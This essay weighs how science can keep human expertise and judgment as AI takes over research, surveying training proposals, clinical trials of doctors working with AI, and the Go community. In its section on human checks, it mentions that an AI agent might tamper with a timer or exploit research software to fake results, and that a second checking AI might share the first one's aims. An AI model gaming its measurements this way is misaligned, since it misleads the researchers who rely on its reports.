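The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research reached their fourth edition in October 2026. According to Heidari and Mohseni, the guidelines rest mainly on accountability, transparency, confidentiality and verification. Such rules help people assign blame and trace mistakes, but disclosing that AI did an analysis doesn't give a scientist practice in doing one.

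In *AI will reorganize science* (*PNAS*, 2026), Hochberg and Thrall pay more attention to how scientists acquire judgment, and warn that science may reorganise itself around AI evaluators. Heidari and Mohseni draw on them to recommend that journals require human judgment in peer review and that senior scientists pass on their own judgment by mentoring younger ones. Mandatory human review would give people regular practice at judging papers, provided reviewers did the work themselves. An editor who suspects that a reviewer has pasted in an AI's report can phone the reviewer and ask about the paper's main argument.

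### Repeating known results by hand

Bisht and colleagues propose making doing hands-on experiments and reproducing known results central to research training, even when a model has already predicted the outcome accurately. They compare this to schools continuing to teach arithmetic after calculators arrived.

Having students reproduce published results themselves would help them acquire tacit knowledge, such as what a contaminated sample looks like or how an instrument behaves when it is about to fail. A supervisor can enforce this fairly easily in a laboratory by watching. However, students who know the right answer may stop looking for mistakes as soon as they get it. A supervisor could prevent this by occasionally assigning a published result that other laboratories have failed to reproduce, without telling the students which one.

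AI is starting to replicate research too. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes Faraday, an agent that replicated claims from a number of papers. It also failed on several papers whose results its developers believe were rigorous and honestly reported. They still want people to learn to replicate papers and to inspect what agents like Faraday produce. When a replication fails, somebody has to work out whether the paper or the replication is wrong. A person whose own experiments have failed because of a dirty flask or a mislabelled file has a better idea of where to look for the mistake.

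As part of their training, students could also do a few of the replications that science needs. King thinks the most direct way to deal with unreliable findings is for more scientists to reproduce each other's work, but that under the current funding and career system they will never confirm more than a small fraction of findings by experiment. But beginners learn the basics most easily from experiments that are known to work, and repeating doubtful ones is more useful to science.

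*AI and the Research-Education Environment of Physics* (2026) makes a similar argument about doctorates. A PhD exists to educate the student as well as to advance the supervisor's research, so it is sometimes better for the student to do by hand what a machine could do. Supervisors would then have to let a student spend a month on a calculation that an agent could finish in a morning.

Neither group has tested its proposal. A fairly simple trial would randomly assign some students to reproduce several known results by hand and others to supervise AI agents doing the same work. A year later, all the students would search unfamiliar papers for planted errors without using AI.

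### Courses and AI-free days

Adding courses on AI is easier than changing all of research training. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, for example, has an AI curriculum for doctors. Knowing how a tool works may help people use it, but it doesn't necessarily protect them from the tool's mistakes. AI misled doctors even after they had taken a 20-hour course. A hospital would also need to test its doctors on cases where the AI is wrong, and to test them without the AI.

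*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026), a proposal for particle physics, recommends against adding a separate AI curriculum to existing software training. Students would learn what AI systems can and can't do, and use them in real analysis tasks. Because working code is no longer good evidence that a student understands it, teachers would put more weight on whether the student can validate, explain and reproduce the result. Students would practice several skills that reviewers need, and teachers could check those skills in person. But this is a course plan, with no results yet from students who have taken it.

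Scheduled work without AI is the most direct way to keep up unaided skill, and a clinic can easily enforce it by switching the system off. The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on whether it works. Doctors in both Poland and Japan regularly worked without AI, but only the Polish doctors seemed to get worse.

Neither study compared doctors who had many AI-free sessions with doctors who had few. A hospital group could randomly assign doctors to work without AI one day in ten, one day in five or every other day, and compare their unaided detection rates a year later. If the drop in Poland came from inattention, the number of AI-free days might matter less than whether doctors know someone will look at their results.

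AI-free days would be much harder to enforce at a desk, where people may use AI anyway, as some of Shen and Tamkin's participants did. A journal's software could withhold the AI's report on a paper until the reviewer submits a verdict, but the reviewer could still open a chatbot in another window. Some researchers may choose to practise without AI, as one Anthropic employee did. Those who have lost interest in the work are less likely to, though they may need the practice more.

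### Assistants that make people think first

If people won't switch AI off, its developers could build it to leave more of the thinking to the user. Richardson and colleagues argue that people develop judgment by attempting something, failing and revising, so an assistant should leave those steps to them. It might supply the next question or a counterexample instead of an answer, and point out an ambiguity without resolving it. Asked why neurons fire more when a screen lights up, such an assistant might ask what else changed when the light came on, without mentioning running.

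The Turkish school experiment is one of the better tests of this idea. Its tutor that gave hints prevented most of the harm but did not improve exam results. Several other trials that Richardson and colleagues describe had mixed results.

In a study by Kestin and colleagues, students whose AI tutor made them do the reasoning learned more, in less time, than students in a class with active teaching. The test came right after the lessons, so it doesn't show how much they retained. Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils for two years in a randomised trial of Khanmigo, a tutor designed to coach rather than give answers. The gains were small, and no bigger than those from ordinary practice software.

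One reason may be that people don't enjoy being questioned by a machine. In a small study by Clin Deffarges and colleagues, one chatbot answered users' questions and another replied with Socratic questions. Most people with the Socratic chatbot disengaged, and they did worse on a test right afterwards. A researcher with a deadline would probably be even less patient than these volunteers, and could switch to a different assistant.

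The most encouraging result came from a simpler measure, giving learners feedback on how they had been using their AI assistant. In a trial with 704 learners, Maier and colleagues found that those who received it became less likely to ask the assistant for the answer, and later did better without it. Rewarding learners for using less help made no difference to how they asked for help or how they did later. A laboratory could easily copy the feedback by showing each student how often they had asked for a solution and how often for a hint.

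The experiment in which novice programmers had to explain their code also suggests that making people do part of the thinking helps them. But all these trials involved people learning something fairly basic. Richardson and colleagues consider the evidence limited and mixed, and note that no randomised trial has followed such abilities over the years in which they normally develop. None of the trials tested whether an assistant can keep an experienced scientist good at judging papers.

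### How much, how often and how many?

None of these proposals specifies how much practice is needed. Heidari and Mohseni require competence rather than a fixed number of repetitions, which is reasonable because some students learn faster than others. They also let each field decide how many verified results it can tolerate without understanding them. But their framework doesn't specify how many people in a field need to be able to pass an examination, or how often they should retake it.

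Each field also needs to define competence. The senior researchers who decide when a student is ready learned their fields without AI, so they probably set a fairly high standard now. In thirty years today's students will be the examiners, and if they have learned less, they may apply a lower standard without realising it. A field could guard against this by keeping a set of papers with planted errors and recording what share of the errors each generation finds.

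In an appendix, Bisht and colleagues ask how many failed experiments AI systems need to learn from, and cite a model that improved after training on 22 successful chemical reactions and 748 artificial failures. They conclude that the answer depends on the field and is itself a research question. Their one-paragraph proposal for students doesn't say how many experiments a student should do.

The aviation rule of three landings in 90 days is poorly justified, but a pilot can tell whether he has met it. A scientific field could set a provisional rule that is just as easy to check. It might require each specialty to have 30 people who can find at least 60% of the errors planted in a set of unfamiliar papers without AI, and to retest them every three years. Anyone who failed would do research without AI for six months and then retake the test. These numbers are guesses, and six months might be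 far too little or more than anyone needs. The field could adjust them using the results of the first two or three rounds of testing.

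## Is keeping humans in research worth what it costs?

Training and retesting people on this scale would be affordable. The earlier estimate for 1,000 specialties was at most 22,000 full-time places, most of them for trainees. If each place cost $200,000 a year, including equipment, the annual bill would be up to $4.4 billion, about a sixth of what the US Department of Energy has requested for nuclear weapons activities in 2027. With 10,000 specialties it would be up to $44 billion, which the world could still afford. Stronger objections than the price are that keeping humans in research could delay cures or give less careful rivals an advantage, and that human checks may not make the results more reliable.

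### If AI could find a cure sooner

Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year, and AI working alone would find a cure six months before a team that insisted on following every step. About 50,000 people would then die because of the delay. King expects AI scientists to make research faster and cheaper, and thinks thousands of them could work together on a single problem, so a six-month gap is plausible.

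Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment as soon as trials show it works, and leave the explanation for later. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding it, and they still use lithium that way. A drug found by AI would carry the label "verified" until somebody could explain it.

This answers much of the objection, because human research delays a cure only if patients can't get the cure until that research is done. A student who repeats an old experiment by hand doesn't make any patient wait. But her salary and her place in the laboratory could have gone towards finding another drug, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that explaining treatments that already work uses money that could be spent on new ones.

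Heidari and Mohseni also argue that a society that uses what nobody understands can't recognise or correct its own mistakes, and gradually gives up control to the systems it relies on. They draw on *After science*, a 2025 article in *Science* in which Evans and Duede observe that AI lets people gain control of nature faster than they come to understand it.

Unexplained treatments become harder to manage as they accumulate, even though doctors got by for a century without understanding anaesthesia. Ten unexplained drugs make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Doctors can't run a trial of every pair, so they use their knowledge of how drugs work to guess which ones are dangerous together. An AI could make those guesses too, but someone would have to decide whether to believe them. This doesn't justify withholding a working drug from a dying patient, and Heidari and Mohseni don't suggest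 it does.

In extreme emergencies, they would let researchers hand the investigation and its interpretation entirely to AI, though people would still choose the goals. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, and researchers must disclose what they skipped and give it priority afterwards. A new pandemic would presumably qualify, but it's hard to say whether a cancer that kills the same number of people every year would. Governments would need to settle the criteria in advance, because it would be hard to organise a vote in the first week of a pandemic.

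### Skills that science has already given up

Geneticists don't read DNA letter by letter, and astronomers don't grind their own lenses. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI and genomics, describes how scientists have long been moving away from raw phenomena and towards supervision, a shift people have rarely managed to reverse. If science recovered from those losses, perhaps it will recover from handing research to AI. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about medicine in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*. They say calculators freed mathematicians to work on harder problems, and they expect AI to do the same for doctors.

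Heidari and Mohseni answer that when researchers lost an understanding of something in the past, other people usually still had it. An astronomer who can't grind a lens can ask an optician. Earlier tools also did only single steps, and people judged the results, whereas AI can do the whole job, including the criticism that would otherwise expose its errors. Mathematicians accepted the computer proof of the four-colour theorem partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program that checked the cases.

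However, experts don't always pass on their understanding. Hardly anyone was ready to replace the ageing experts on the classification of finite simple groups, yet other mathematicians kept using the theorem. This supports the critics, since a field can evidently work for decades with a result that almost nobody in it could explain. But the experts thought the danger serious enough to spend decades on a second proof, and Aschbacher and Smith could fill the gap in the first one because they still understood the subject.

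The comparison with calculators works best for people who have already learned arithmetic. Someone who knows how to multiply but types 12 × 400 instead of 12 × 40 will probably notice that 4,800 is too big, while someone who never learned may not. Oettl and colleagues accept this point about beginners, and consider never-skilling (never learning a skill) a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling (losing one).

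### Does a better machine need a human check?

If AI is better than people at a task, a person who checks its answers may make them worse. The usual evidence is the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 did much better alone than doctors did with its help. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* urges caution about this result. The effect of GPT-4 on the doctors' scores could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 8, and the comparison with the model alone was exploratory. In another trial, with 92 doctors deciding how to manage patients, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

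*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on difficult kidney cases. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, could each name three possible diagnoses, and an answer counted as correct if it included the right one. The paper also cites a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two ways for doctors to work with an AI.

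| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 2026 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the newer trials AI clearly helped the doctors, but they still did worse than the AI by itself. In the kidney trial, this was because they often didn't adopt correct suggestions. Doctors in the AI group gave their own answer before seeing GPT-5's. In the 178 cases where the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor ended up with the correct diagnosis only 85 times. But of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may protect people from automation bias but also make them too stubborn.

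For every 100 cases like these, requiring a doctor's approval would have led to about 20 fewer correct diagnoses. But real patients don't arrive as tidy written cases built around a single diagnosis. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic and the doctors were experienced. Many of those studies must have used older models, so the share would probably be higher today.

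Even if AI does better than people in every comparison, people may still be needed to check its work. Suppose a hospital compares 50 of an AI's diagnoses with biopsies each month. If the AI is usually right 90% of the time, about 45 should match. If the laboratory then changes one of its tests and the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, only about 30 will match, which is far too few to be bad luck. People can notice this without being better than the AI at diagnosing any patient, but someone has to know whether a biopsy settles the question and work out what changed.

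Hospitals have missed failures of this kind. Sánchez describes a model already in clinical use that was supposed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent evaluation found that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model gave the higher score to the right patient only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Routine use hadn't revealed the problem. A doctor can see when a prediction contradicts the patient in front of her, but someone has to compare many predictions with what happened to see that they are poor overall.

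A person can spot such a failure even when much weaker than the machine. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, in 14 of 15 games (ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions. Now humans are making a comeback*). But another program had found the weakness he used, and the score clearly showed who had won.

Research results often can't be checked against a score or a biopsy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI found surprising designs for quantum optics experiments and surprising ways to control fusion reactors, and warns that AI may also learn to exploit the research software instead of doing honest research. An agent that reports its code runs a hundred times faster may have had a brilliant idea or tampered with the timer. Another AI could investigate, but it might share the first one's aims or blind spots.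 A person who merely approves each result wouldn't help much either. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that being in the loop doesn't guarantee that someone understands the system or can influence it.

So the trials give good reason not to make people approve every answer, but little reason to stop keeping people who can test the system independently. Heidari and Mohseni admit that this practical reason for human checks would matter less if people could verify that AI shared their aims. They would still want people to understand science for its own sake and to decide together what science is for.

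### The case for automating more

Some scientists want AI to do far more research and still expect people to matter. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue that AI offers science more than speed. Many fields have far too many possible theories for people to examine, so researchers use intuition to pick a few promising ones. AI agents could propose and test theories on a scale that people can't. Some of the team built Denario, a system of cooperating agents. In one demonstration, it identified on its own the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity free of a fatal defect.

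Jimenez and colleagues think that perhaps the great majority of papers extend or recombine existing ideas, and that AI can do this work very well. People would decide which possibilities matter, invent new concepts and take responsibility for where science goes. This would free scientists from a lot of drudgery. If most papers are routine, it's hard to justify having people write them just for the results.

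It is hard to see how anyone would learn to do the remaining part. Jimenez and colleagues write that great discoveries came from years of immersion and frustration, and they worry that scientists who hand their struggles to AI will lose patience with uncertainty. But scientists have mostly gained that immersion through the incremental work that AI would now do. The paper calls for new kinds of training, but none of its seven recommendations specifies what a student should still do by hand.

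Their division of labour may also be out of date. They published in June 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A person chose the general approach, but the proof is hard to describe as a routine extension of earlier work. If AI can also make conceptual leaps, people will need a reason to practise other than being the only ones who can.

### Rivals who skip the checks

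A laboratory that drops human checks can work faster, and the share of time it saves grows as AI improves. Suppose a project takes AI nine days and a person needs one more day to check it. Skipping the check saves a tenth of the time. If better AI cuts the nine days to one, skipping the check saves half.

*Scientific slop* is pessimistic about resisting such pressure. It argues that people give up a technology only if a substitute exists, they would gain little by breaking ranks, or regulators can control it at a single point, and that AI meets none of these conditions. One of its examples is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. They relaxed these precautions within a decade as competition grew, although they had also become less worried about the risks.

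Competition with rivals is a stronger argument against banning automated research than against training people to judge it. A country can automate nearly all its research and still pay some people to stay competent, whether or not its rivals do the same. Only checks that delay results put it at a disadvantage, so it makes sense to save those for decisions that are hard to reverse and audit everything else afterwards.

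Funders can pay for that practice. Heidari and Mohseni want them to count time spent mentoring as a legitimate cost of a grant, and to ask applicants how they will use AI and still understand their own work. Journals can insist on a human reviewer and limit how many papers each author submits. They can't do much about hidden AI use because disclosure is voluntary and impossible to police, as Jimenez and colleagues point out. The same researchers suggest that papers come with a machine-readable record of what the agents did and code that others can rerun.

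None of this binds a company that needs neither grants nor journals. Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that this makes their rules insufficient. They can only encourage companies to publish results openly, with proofs that others can check, and to help pay for the work of understanding those results.

Governments have more power over research that needs a laboratory or a licence. Jimenez and colleagues propose that laboratories which run experiments for remote customers should require a named person's logged approval before an AI starts one. A drug regulator could similarly ask a company's scientists to defend their evidence in person, without AI. Such rules would give companies a commercial reason to employ people who understand the work. They would have little effect in mathematics or software, where nobody needs a laboratory or a licence, and a government can't easily impose them abroad.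 Although it can refuse to approve a foreign drug, it can't stop a foreign laboratory from making discoveries without human scientists.

### Would people carry on anyway?

Chess and Go players kept practising after machines overtook them. Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion, says AI hasn't hurt chess and people still want to watch humans play, according to The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*. But Lee Sedol, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired in 2019 because he thought AI was unbeatable.

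The Go players who stayed got better. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the best move the program could find. The quality of human play had barely changed in 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other very strong programs. Players also began departing from known sequences earlier in the game.

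To check whether the players had only memorised the AI's moves, Shin and colleagues looked at situations where memory wouldn't help. Play also improved among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the AI's choice, after the opponent had made a move the AI wouldn't have, and after move 20, when nearly every game is new. Other changes in the Go world could have contributed, but the timing makes AI the most likely cause. So experts who work with better machines don't always lose their skills.

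Some people think Go has become less creative. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now copy AI moves in daily training instead of developing their own style, and that the top player, Shin Jinseo, picks the same move as AI over 37% of the time. That figure alone isn't alarming, because about 40% of moves in the 1950–2021 data also matched the AI's choice. The two counts may not be comparable, though.

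In 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo with a head start worth about 18 points, and won two of them (Lantz, in *Go Lives*). In one he used a long, complicated sequence that he had learned by studying KataGo's answers. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed, thinks Shin was better than KataGo at working out sequences of moves, but KataGo was far better at judging which of the resulting positions was good. This is one teacher's opinion about one match, but it is a reason to doubt that AI will do the legwork in science and leave the judging to people.

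Scientists would find it harder to carry on than Go players. Professional Go players study with AI but must play without it, so the rules reward unaided skill. Two wealthy fans arranged Shin Jinseo's match, with a car and a large cash prize, because they enjoy watching a person play well, but hardly anyone will pay extra for a battery because a human designed it. Go players can also use KataGo to see how many points any move was worth, while a biologist may wait months to learn whether an experiment was a good idea.

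Mathematics is the science people are most likely to keep doing after AI surpasses them, as they have kept playing Go. A mathematician needs little more than free time, and she can use a proof checker to find her mistakes. Biologists may love their work just as much, but they can't run a laboratory in their spare time, so most will keep practising only if somebody pays for it.
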